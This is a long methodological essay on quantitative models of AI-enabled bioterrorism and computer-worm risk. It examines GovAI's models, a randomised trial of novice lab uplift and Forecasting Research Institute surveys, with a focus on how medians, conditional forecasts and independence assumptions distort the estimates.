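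Splitting the population accounts for differences between groups but not within them, so among science graduates the model still multiplies average skill by average intent. If the capable graduates were five times as likely to try as the average science graduate, the probability of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be 3.9% instead of 1.13%. If they were a fifth as likely, it would be 0.6%. The evidence Righetti cites is mixed. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that people with more expertise would be more likely to consider an attack and to think it worth trying, but research on lone terrorists finds that many are incompetent and make operational mistakes.

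Skill also makes success at one step of an attack depend on success at others, as it does in SaferAI's models. After reviewers pointed this out, Righetti estimated practical success only among people who could already do the laboratory work. In the text, he says this change raises the novices' rate from about 20% to 50%, but his tables use 26% or 33%. Using 50% would raise the probability of an epidemic in the AI scenario from 1.13% to 1.95%.

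AI can weaken this selection effect. Suppose one science graduate in 100 can do the laboratory work unaided, and has a 50% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. If AI enables ten more, who have only the ordinary 20% chance, the average among all eleven falls to 23%. Laboratory help would then multiply the number of people who can make the virus by eleven, but the number who can carry out an attack by only five. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this, and leaves the practical success rate unchanged. His result therefore depends on AI crossing both the laboratory and planning thresholds, even though the planning threshold doesn't change any number in the model.

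### Attempt rates from a handful of cases

The attempt rate is the hardest input to estimate. One database that Righetti consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A separate review found about two science graduates who might have sought an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. Righetti treats these graduates as two events in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year.

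A rate estimated from only two events is very uncertain. If attempts occur independently, the 95% interval for the long-run average over the same period runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. This range doesn't account for possible error in the count itself, which rests partly on a subjective judgment about what the two people would have done, since neither attempted an epidemic attack.

Comparisons with other violence don't narrow the range much. Righetti uses plots against US presidents as one reference class and puts the rate at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. Dividing the same 32 plots by the whole US population since 1945 would give a rate roughly fifty times lower. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million per year, and Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question. He settles on 0.03, with a 90% range from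 0.003 to 0.3.

The model's rate of intent should describe people capable of an attack, but the reference classes measure intent among people in general. If Righetti's rates applied to everyone in the three groups, 2.6 people a year would attempt an attack, or more than 80 over the period in which the database lists 13 cases. One possible explanation for the gap is that most attempts never become public. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison, for which the public record shows about one US incident every three years, while some experts think the true figure is above ten a year. Another possible explanation is that people who would fail rarely try, in which case the rate among capable people is higher than the rate for the whole group.

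The absence of a successful attack doesn't settle the question either. If the yearly probability of an epidemic were 0.15%, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 93%. If it were 1.4%, the top of Righetti's range, the chance would still be 49%. Fifty years without an epidemic therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one.

The rate may also vary over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that publicity might inspire imitators. A wave like this raises the rate for many potential attackers at once, so several attempts in the same year become more likely than if each attacker decided independently.

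### Attackers who respond to their chances

People may become more willing to attack as success gets easier. Righetti contrasts someone who expects a year's work for a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months' work for a 20% chance. He therefore doubles intent among science graduates and others in the AI scenario, which alone accounts for nearly half of the increase in risk. No data determine the size of the change, and he suggests that future models link success and intent explicitly.

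Raising both the laboratory success rate and intent has a much larger effect than raising either alone. In a separate test, Righetti varies only the values for science graduates. A success rate of 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year, and an intent of one per million gives fewer than 33,000. Together, they give more than 100,000.

US government analysts faced a similar problem in 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism risk with an event tree, a diagram in which each branch has a probability. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) critically reviews that work. One chapter, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, argues that event trees alone are insufficient because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions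 to achieve their aims. The department's tree, as the National Academies show it, starts with how often attacks begin and then gives probabilities for the attackers' choices, including the target and the biological agent.

A model that treats attackers' choice of method as chance can misjudge how a change affects their success rate. Suppose attackers have two methods, each with a 10% chance of success, and an analyst assumes that half will use each. If a new defence blocks one method completely, the overall success rate falls to 5% under that assumption, but it stays at 10% if attackers notice the defence and switch. If AI instead raises one method's success rate to 30%, the same assumption gives an overall rate of 20%, but attackers who switch to that method succeed 30% of the time.

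Attackers don't always choose the best option. Righetti cites the view that terrorists are often not very strategic, so their behaviour probably falls between fixed choices and perfect ones. The National Research Council also criticised the department for building models with far more detail than the data could support, and a full model of attackers' decisions could easily have the same fault. Testing a few plausible responses, as Righetti does, seems more reasonable when there are only two relevant cases to learn from.

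### A measured success rate

Laboratory success is easier to study than intent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), on which Righetti is a senior author, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. In one group, 77 participants could use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

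Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These participant frequencies only roughly indicate the underlying rates, since standard 95% intervals run from 2% to 13% with AI and from 3% to 14% without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from AI, but it didn't rule one out.

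Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to also combine the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is epistemic because it describes uncertainty about AI's average effect, and it would narrow with more participants. The model also includes a separate term for each participant's skill. It can estimate differences in skill because each person faced several tasks, and someone who does well on many of them is probably skilled and not just lucky. A larger trial would measure these differences more precisely without reducing them.

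A 1.42-fold uplift for science graduates in Righetti's model raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.153% to 0.167%. The ends of the uplift's range give 0.145% and 0.204%. Even the upper end is far below the AI scenario, partly because that scenario measures uplift in percentage points. A gain of 10 points is an elevenfold increase from 1%, but only a 2.5-fold increase from the trial's 6.6%. A trial could therefore meet Righetti's threshold with an uplift that would raise a 1% success rate to only 2.5%. Anyone using such a trial in the model has to decide whether the ratio or the difference carries over to the harder task of making a dangerous virus.

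The trial also raises doubts about the expert judgments behind the model. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The first forecast was nearly twice the observed rate, and the second was five times the observed rate. Righetti's laboratory success rates rely partly on a survey of similar people, so they may also be too high. However, participants did better than expected on one core task.

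Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both AI models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial also provides little evidence about the most persistent attackers. Participants received hourly pay and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, so the trial could barely measure differences in persistence. It also lasted only eight weeks, while most successful science graduates in Righetti's model work for at least a year.

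## GovAI's computer worm model: rare attacks and very large losses

Righetti has since applied a similar approach to computer worms, which spread between machines without further help from the attacker. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Since 2009, only two such worms have caused damage of $1 billion or more: North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, both in 2017. A worse one might cost $100 billion, so the expected loss depends heavily on worms more damaging than any so far.

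These worms are hard to build mainly because they need what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit". This code takes over machines remotely, gains at least administrator rights, requires no action by the user, and works on more than 10 million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti ask how much the risk would grow if AI let ordinary hackers develop their own. They leave out worms that adapt after release, such as the AI-powered laboratory prototype described in Scientific American.

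### Five classes of attacker

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They calculate each class's yearly attack probability, p, by multiplying the chance that its members can build a major worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it. The chance of an attack by at least one class is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅), which treats the classes as independent. Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the year's first major worm. They don't count later worms, because the first one might prompt better security or inspire imitators.

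Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in mid-2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts, two of whom answered a shorter version. The second, around the turn of the year, had 13 superforecasters and 4 experts. The willingness medians below come from the second wave, so each expert median is the midpoint between the middle two of four answers.

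| Class | Number of attackers | Able to build the worm today (Halstead and Righetti) | At least one willing (Halstead and Righetti) | At least one willing (experts) | At least one willing (superforecasters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | about 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | under 0.01% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal groups and similar teams | 100–1,000 | 2% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
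| Second-tier cyber states | 10–50 | 33% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading cyber states | about 5 | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Putting Halstead and Righetti's central estimates into the formula gives a 4.2% annual chance of an attack without further progress in AI, nearly all of it from states. Using the survey medians for ability and willingness gives 38% with the experts' answers and 26% with the superforecasters'. The experts' figure is higher mainly because they think states are much more willing to attack.

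### A quarter of the hackers, or a 25% chance

In the survey's AI scenario, respondents had to assume that a study finds that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers (the professionals in the table) to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They also had to assume that anyone can download the AI and run it without safeguards.

This 25% is a share of a population, so 2,500 of 10,000 hackers could do it. But the model assumes for simplicity that everyone in a class has the same ability, so a capability of 25% means a 25% chance that all 10,000 can do it and a 75% chance that none can.

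Estimating the number of willing hackers gives a much higher chance of attack than multiplying the two probabilities. If anyone with an elite exploit can also build the rest of the worm, multiplying the 25% chance of capability by Halstead and Righetti's 85% chance of willingness gives a 21% chance of an attack by a professional hacker. But if hackers decide independently, an 85% chance of at least one willing hacker implies an average of 1.9 willing hackers a year. If a quarter of them are capable, an average of 0.47 are both willing and capable, and the chance of at least one is 38%. With the superforecasters' 99% chance of willingness, the first method gives 25% and the second gives 68%. Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate input, which would make the second calculation possible.

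The ability to build the rest of the worm matters even more. Halstead and Righetti give professional hackers only an 8% chance of being able to do this when they already have an exploit. If AI helps these hackers only with exploits, and nothing changes for the other classes, the yearly chance of an attack in the formula rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also removes their remaining technical obstacles, it rises to 25%. Halstead and Righetti expect an AI that is good at exploits to help with the other tasks too, since both depend on general coding ability. Whether it would is uncertain, and the answer would apply to all these hackers at once.

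### Willing people and willing states

Willingness is high for hobbyists and professionals because there are so many of them. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, and in a population of a million, someone would probably release one again.

For states, the willingness figures mostly reflect ignorance of what a few governments intend. For the leading states, Halstead and Righetti draw on one precedent in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives a rate of about 4% a year. They also multiply a 0.4% to 4% yearly chance of war between such states by a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would then use a worm. A government's readiness to use a worm in a war may stay the same for decades, even though whether a war starts can change from year to year.

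A 3% yearly willingness could therefore mean that a capable state attacks at random, on average once every 33 years. It could also mean a 3% credence that some state would attack every year if it could. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 26% under the first interpretation and 3% under the second. Halstead and Righetti convert their figures into intervals, such as one attack every 20 to 100 years, which fit only the first interpretation.

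### Two worms from one leak

Two major worms occurred between 2009 and 2025, or about one every eight years, which Halstead and Righetti convert into a yearly probability of 13%. But both worms followed the same leak within two months, so only one of the 17 years had a major attack, which is 6%. The formula can't represent such clusters because it treats the classes as independent, whereas a leaked exploit or a newly released AI model makes several classes more capable at once.

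The damage from the two worms is also uncertain. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among companies further down their supply chains. A rougher method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost output, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $10 billion. For WannaCry, they extrapolate from losses in the English health service to a total of about $1 billion, and consider up to $4 billion credible.

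WannaCry and NotPetya could easily have done more harm. A researcher found a kill switch in WannaCry's code and activated it seven hours into the attack, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. So even a perfect record of past losses would give only two draws from a wide distribution. The damage input combines this variation between attacks with ignorance about how much damage the worst attacks could do.

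### The chance of a worm and the expected damage

Halstead and Righetti's simulation suggests that the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. In the first wave of the survey, they also asked directly for the chance of at least one worm in 2026 that causes $10 billion or more in damage, and for the expected damage from all data-damaging worms that year.

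The median chance rose about 3.5 times among experts and 3 times among superforecasters. Median expected damage rose 4.5 times and 3.3 times. The last two rows of the table show what these medians imply if worms strike independently and only those above $10 billion matter:

| | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, AI scenario | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, AI scenario |
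| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one $10 billion worm | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| Implied worms per year | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Implied damage per worm | $120 billion | $127 billion | $195 billion | $203 billion |

The two outputs can rise by different factors. The chance of at least one worm can't exceed 100%, but expected damage grows with every additional worm. If the average rose from one worm a year to five, the chance of at least one would rise from 63% to 99%, while expected damage would rise fivefold. If instead every worm became twice as costly, expected damage would double, but the chance of a $10 billion worm would rise only if some worms had previously caused less damage than that.

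In the survey, a higher attack rate explains nearly all of the increase in expected damage. The experts' probability rises from 12% to 41%, which implies 4.2 times as many worms per year. Expected damage rises 4.5 times, so the implied damage per worm barely changes. This is slightly surprising, because some respondents thought that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause massive damage by accident.

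The implied damage per worm is also very high, at or above the amounts that Halstead and Righetti consider a worst case. Smaller worms don't explain this, because even if they caused $2 billion of damage every year, the four figures would still be between $104 billion and $191 billion.

Clustering could explain more of it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 43% chance that AI will cause an average of three major worms a year, and a 57% chance that defenders will prevent them all. The chance of at least one worm is still 41%, but the expected number is now 1.3 instead of 0.53. The average worm then has to cause only $52 billion in damage to produce an expected loss of $67 billion. A forecast of the chance of at least one worm doesn't show whether the expert expects this kind of clustering.

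GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so $67 billion from worms would add about an eighth. But ordinary cybercrime causes losses every year, while the experts' median implies a 59% chance of no $10 billion worm even in the AI scenario.

All the AI-scenario figures also depend on whether AI gives hackers this much help, which is a one-off fact. Someone who thought this 20% likely and otherwise accepted the experts' medians would put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 18%. Applying that 18% independently to each later year would be a mistake, because once anyone can download such an AI, it stays available.

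Respondents thought AI would reach this level around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two for an earlier model. They can't rule out that an openly available model this capable would meet their condition.

### Medians that may describe nobody

Dividing the median expected loss by the median probability may give a loss per worm that no respondent believes, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three respondents expect, respectively, a 5% chance of a $1 trillion worm, a 12% chance of a $20 billion worm, and a 40% chance of a $40 billion worm. Their expected losses are $50 billion, $2.4 billion and $16 billion. Dividing the median expected loss of $16 billion by the median chance of 12% gives about $133 billion per worm,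 which is far from all three respondents' estimates.

A median can also triple when no respondent's estimate rises by a similar factor. If three respondents change their probabilities from 5%, 12% and 40% to 41%, 12% and 45%, the median rises from 12% to 41%, although one person's estimate has risen eightfold, another's hasn't changed, and the third's has barely moved. Calculating each person's increase first and then taking the median would better measure how much respondents think AI raises the probability.

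There were so few experts that replacing one or two could also have changed the results. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other, and nobody will be able to score most forecasts about a hypothetical AI. Halstead and Righetti describe the evidence as fragmentary and treat their estimates as order-of-magnitude guides.

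### How much the worst case matters

Suppose there is a 15% chance each year of one worm that costs $10 billion or more, and no chance of a second. The expected loss still depends on the largest possible loss and on how quickly larger losses become less likely. A loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely to be exceeded in the middle column below, and about a third as likely in the right-hand column, until the distribution is cut off at the maximum loss.

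| Largest possible loss | Expected yearly loss, thinner tail | Expected yearly loss, heavier tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $3.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $150 billion | $4.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $1 trillion | $7.0 billion | $15 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $47 billion |

Expected losses can therefore differ by a factor of twelve for the same 15%, and two past worms are too few to tell which column is right.

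The survey answers are sensitive to the same extremes. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that, without further AI progress, worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage, depending on where in the range the loss falls. The superforecasters' median for total expected damage was $10 billion.

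In their own model, Halstead and Righetti use damages of $1 billion to $150 billion, although elsewhere they give $10 billion as the lower bound. If that range is the central 90% of a lognormal distribution, the median loss is $12 billion and the mean is $39 billion. About 45% of that mean comes from the 5% of losses above $150 billion. Raising the lower bound to $10 billion would triple the median but raise the mean by only 40%. As in Righetti's bioterrorism report, the headline results are medians across simulation runs, so they probably understate the expected loss.

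Halstead and Righetti find the survey's figures for expected damage without further AI progress implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. They argue that small worms can't account for the difference. Trillion-dollar worms could, and the historical record is little evidence against them, because if such a loss has a 0.1% chance each year, there is a 98% chance of seeing none in 17 years.

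Their analysis of how worms spread is a stronger reason to doubt the highest figures. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours, and another 12 hours at that pace would imply $2.2 trillion in damage. But defenders would disconnect and patch machines during that time, and the worm would slow as it ran out of new targets. Costs would also grow more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have shut down. The insurer Lloyd's estimated damage of $85 billion to $193 billion in its scenarios for an extreme worm. If these limits hold for worms built with AI, expected losses in the tens of billions would require several major worms a year, or a chance of one much higher than 15%.

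## The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic forecasts: what one number contains

GovAI's models calculate a yearly probability from separate estimates of skill, willingness and luck. A simpler approach is to ask people for the final probability, as Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

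In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) had reached a certain level of ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%, but safeguards brought it back down to 0.4%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

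FRI later put nearly the same question to 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This version also counted accidental releases, and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again report a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Answers in the middle half therefore differed by a factor of up to 200.

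### Three beliefs behind the same 0.3%

A forecaster who answers 0.3% has averaged over every yearly rate they think possible, so the answer is the mean of one of Kaplan and Garrick's curves.

One forecaster might be sure that such epidemics happen at a steady rate of 0.3% a year. Another might have 10% credence that the rate is 3%, and otherwise think that nobody can cause such an epidemic. A third might have 1% credence in a rate of 30%. All three would answer 0.3% for 2028, but they disagree about the next thirty years:

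| Belief about the yearly rate | At least one epidemic in 30 years | Two or more | Yearly forecast after 30 years without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 10% credence in 3%, otherwise zero | 6.0% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 1% credence in 30%, otherwise zero | 1.0% | 1.0% | under 0.0001% |

The first figure in the top row is 1 − 0.997³⁰, and the one below it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.97³⁰). The expected number of epidemics is 0.09 in every row. Forecasters who are unsure of the rate think an epidemic will probably never happen, but that if one does, more are likely to follow.

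If an epidemic happened in the first year, the first forecaster would stay at 0.3%, while the second would move to 3% and the third to 30%.

Real forecasters' beliefs are less tidy, but some of the facts behind them are all-or-nothing in this way. In Righetti's survey, most answers to whether a suitable pathogen is already known were close to yes or close to no. Someone who thinks the danger depends on that fact holds something like the second or third belief. Asking only about 2028 doesn't distinguish these people from someone who is confident of a steady low rate.

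### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

A modeller who needs the risk over thirty years might treat 0.3% as a known annual frequency and get 8.6%. If the forecaster held the second belief, that calculation overstates the chance of at least one epidemic by more than two-fifths and understates the chance of two or more by a factor of six.

Modellers also convert in the other direction, from a long period to a single year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic model of the benefits and dangers of scientific progress, takes its danger rates from a forecasting tournament about catastrophes before 2100. It spreads cumulative probabilities evenly over the 77 years from 2023. For example, a total of 30.1% becomes a 0.46% chance each year, because 0.699 to the power 1/77 is 0.9954.

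A constant yearly rate reproduces the forecast for 2100 exactly, but it may be wrong for every earlier date. If the forecasters had 35% credence in a yearly rate of about 2.5% and 65% credence in zero, the total by 2100 would still be about 30%. But the chance in the first ten years would be 7.9%, compared with 4.5% under the constant rate. If nothing had happened after 67 years, the chance in the last ten would be 2.0%, while the constant rate would still give 4.5%. Each year without the event is some evidence that the rate is zero, and a model with a known rate leaves this evidence out.

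The direction of the error depends on which question the forecasters answered. When the true rate is unknown but constant, extending a one-year forecast to a longer period overstates the chance of at least one event, and converting a long-run forecast to a shorter period understates it. If the rate instead rises because AI makes attacks easier every year, the thirty-year risk could be well above 8.6%.

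### Putting a range around an average

Modellers often want to show how uncertain the 0.3% is. Suppose one of them uses it as the median of a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from 0.03% to 3%. The mean of this distribution is 0.8%, so if each epidemic kills a million people, expected deaths rise from 3,000 to 8,000 a year without any new evidence about epidemics.

The extra deaths appear because the modeller counts the forecaster's uncertainty twice. The forecaster had already allowed for the possibility of a 3% rate when answering 0.3%, and the modeller then allowed for it again. To represent the forecaster's uncertainty correctly, the modeller would need a distribution over possible rates with a *mean* of 0.3%. With the same relative width, that distribution would have a median of 0.11% and a 90% range from about 0.011% to 1.1%.

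GovAI's bioterrorism report also gives similar ranges. Reviewers of its model gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for expected deaths per year, and Righetti shows the median of each across reviewers. Expected deaths are already an average over everything the reviewer thinks might happen, so it isn't obvious what the percentiles refer to. They might describe uncertainty about the long-run death rate, which would make sense, but they might instead describe how much the reviewer's estimate could change with more thought, or how much deaths vary between years.

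Taking the median of each percentile can also hide disagreement among forecasters. Suppose three people give ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10% for the yearly rate. The median lower end is 0.1% and the median upper end is 1%, so the combined range is the same as the second person's. It spans a factor of 10, while the three ranges together span a factor of 10,000.

### What a median does to uncertainty

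The survey's 0.3% reflects three kinds of uncertainty. Each forecaster is unsure of the rate of epidemics, the forecasters disagree with each other, and even if the rate were known, chance would determine whether an epidemic happened in 2028.

When forecasters each give a single number, their individual uncertainty is lost before anyone calculates a median. If all 46 experts had answered 0.3%, they would seem to agree, even if half were sure of a steady 0.3% rate and the other half thought there was a 10% chance that the rate was 3%.

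Taking the median removes most of the disagreement among respondents. If everyone in the top quarter changed their answer from 1% to 20%, the median would stay at 0.3%, but the mean would rise by nearly five percentage points. The rule for combining the probabilities can therefore affect the result more than the respondents' knowledge of viruses does.

The interval around each median in FRI's charts is a 95% confidence interval for the median itself. It indicates how much the median might have differed if FRI had recruited other experts of the same kind. When 46 answers are sorted by size, a standard interval of this type runs roughly from the 17th to the 30th, which leaves out more than two-thirds of the respondents. Recruiting four times as many experts would halve the interval's width, even if they were no more certain and disagreed just as much.

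The median reflects chance only as an average. If a modeller drew answers at random from the survey and multiplied each by a million deaths, the middle half of the results would range from 50 to 10,000 deaths a year. As in SaferAI's simulations, that range describes opinions about an average rather than possible death tolls, since an epidemic that qualifies by its death toll kills more than 100,000 people.

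Disagreement can also shrink without much change in what people know. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters each other's answers and the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Of the 65 who replied again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range. The trial provided evidence about one step of an attack, but people who see that their answer is unusual may also move towards the group, and the survey can't separate the two effects. A modeller who used the spread of answers to measure uncertainty would conclude that understanding had improved a lot.

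### Forecasts that depend on a test result

The forecast rises from 0.3% to 1.5% on the condition that AI matches the virologists by the first quarter of 2026, the date in the question. Whether that happens is a one-off fact that is the same for every possible attacker. The rise is therefore not an effect of AI like the uplift in GovAI's models, though it is easy to read it that way.

The 0.3% already includes some chance that the condition holds. For a consistent forecaster:

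0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the probability they assign to AI passing the test in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, c can't be above 20%. If c is 10%, then r is 0.17%, and the risk is nine times as high if AI passes as if it doesn't. The familiar factor of five compares the risk if AI passes with the overall risk, which is a weighted average of the two cases.

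Part of the difference also comes from something other than the ability that the test measures. People who imagine AI matching top virologists in early 2026 will also conclude that progress is fast, and that the AI of 2028 will be better at many other things. That part of the increase would remain even if the developer never released the model that passed. A company that wants to know how much risk its own model adds needs to ask a different question: how much would the risk change if the model were released and everything else stayed the same?

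FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and found that it already met the condition by matching a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics might therefore be five times more likely than a year earlier.

That would follow if the experts kept their 1.5% forecast after learning how and when AI had passed, but the second panel's forecasts suggest they might not. FRI surveyed that panel after August 2025, when AI had already met the condition, and its median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different members and some of the second panel may not have known about the o3 result. Still, the second panel's definition of an outbreak was at least as broad in one respect, since large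 economic damage was enough to qualify.

One possible explanation is that the test was easier than people had assumed. Someone who thinks AI will match virologists only once it can guide an amateur through real laboratory work will give a high conditional forecast. If AI passes five years early and amateurs still struggle, that person can reasonably revise their view of the test. A conditional forecast holds when the forecaster learns only that the condition is true, but in practice people learn much more at the same time.

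Developers make the same distinction when they report scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the best on this test, where human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. The report says the test measures practical virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Forecasts of outbreak risk rose less for comparable AI improvements on tasks closer to laboratory work. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the novice trial in 2026 in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%. The forecasters didn't expect either result soon. Their median prediction was that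 7% of people with AI would complete the tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But forecasters had also wrongly predicted that AI wouldn't pass the virology test until after 2030.

### When a safeguard might fail

The forecast of 0.4% with safeguards assumes that AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It also assumes that developers keep their most capable models closed and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

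For one person with these median views, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. That person might think the safeguards stop about nine in ten of the additional attacks, or might have about 90% credence that they stop all of them and 10% credence that they stop none.

The two beliefs imply almost the same chance of at least one epidemic over thirty years, 11.3% and 11.0%, so confusing them barely changes a modeller's total. The difference matters more for deciding what to do next. If the safeguards either work or fail completely, a serious attempt to defeat them could show which, and if they fail, the yearly risk is 1.25%. If they stop nine attacks in ten, the attempt would mostly confirm what people already thought.

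### Why one number may be enough

A single probability is enough for a bet on a single event. A contract that pays $1 million if a human-caused epidemic occurs in 2028 is worth $3,000 to anyone whose forecast is 0.3%, whatever probability curve that forecast summarizes. The same is true for a government deciding whether a measure is worth its cost for that year alone. The curve matters when the contract covers more years. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays once, on the first epidemic within thirty years, is worth about $86,000 to someone sure of a steady 0.3% annual risk and about $60,000 to someone with 10% credence in a steady 3% and 90% in zero.

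Single numbers are also easy to score. Under a standard scoring rule, such as the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, people do best on average by giving their honest probability. A range around a probability can't be scored this way, because nobody observes the true rate for 2028. Most inputs in misuse models are just as hard to check, so a forecast that events can prove badly wrong has an advantage.

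However, checking forecasts of rare events against outcomes is slow. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that favours a forecast of 0.005% over one of 0.3% by a ratio of only 1.003. It would take about a thousand such years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even an outbreak might not settle the matter. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks a similar question about the years before 2030, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*. It requires an engineered organism to have caused widespread disease, and investigators may never agree on where an outbreak came from.

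Parry and colleagues tried a faster method. They scored people on questions about the novice trial, then looked at the epidemic forecasts of the 15 most accurate. Those 15 gave a median of 0.18%, somewhat below the full panel's 0.3%. But the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold range, so people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial can apparently still disagree widely about how likely an epidemic is.

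People also find very small probabilities hard to express. The comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about FRI's earlier tournament, discuss a survey in which changing the question format lowered the public's risk estimates by six orders of magnitude. One commenter attributed this to people thinking in numbers from 1 to 99 when they see a percentage sign. Experts may be less affected by the format, but modelers who multiply such answers should not treat the difference between 0.3% and 0.1% as a finding.

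### Expert forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers AI risk in general. In its survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median generalist forecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and less often deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The published highlights contain no question about epidemics, so these results don't update the 0.3% figure.

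The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Here the condition was the speed of AI progress up to 2030:

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

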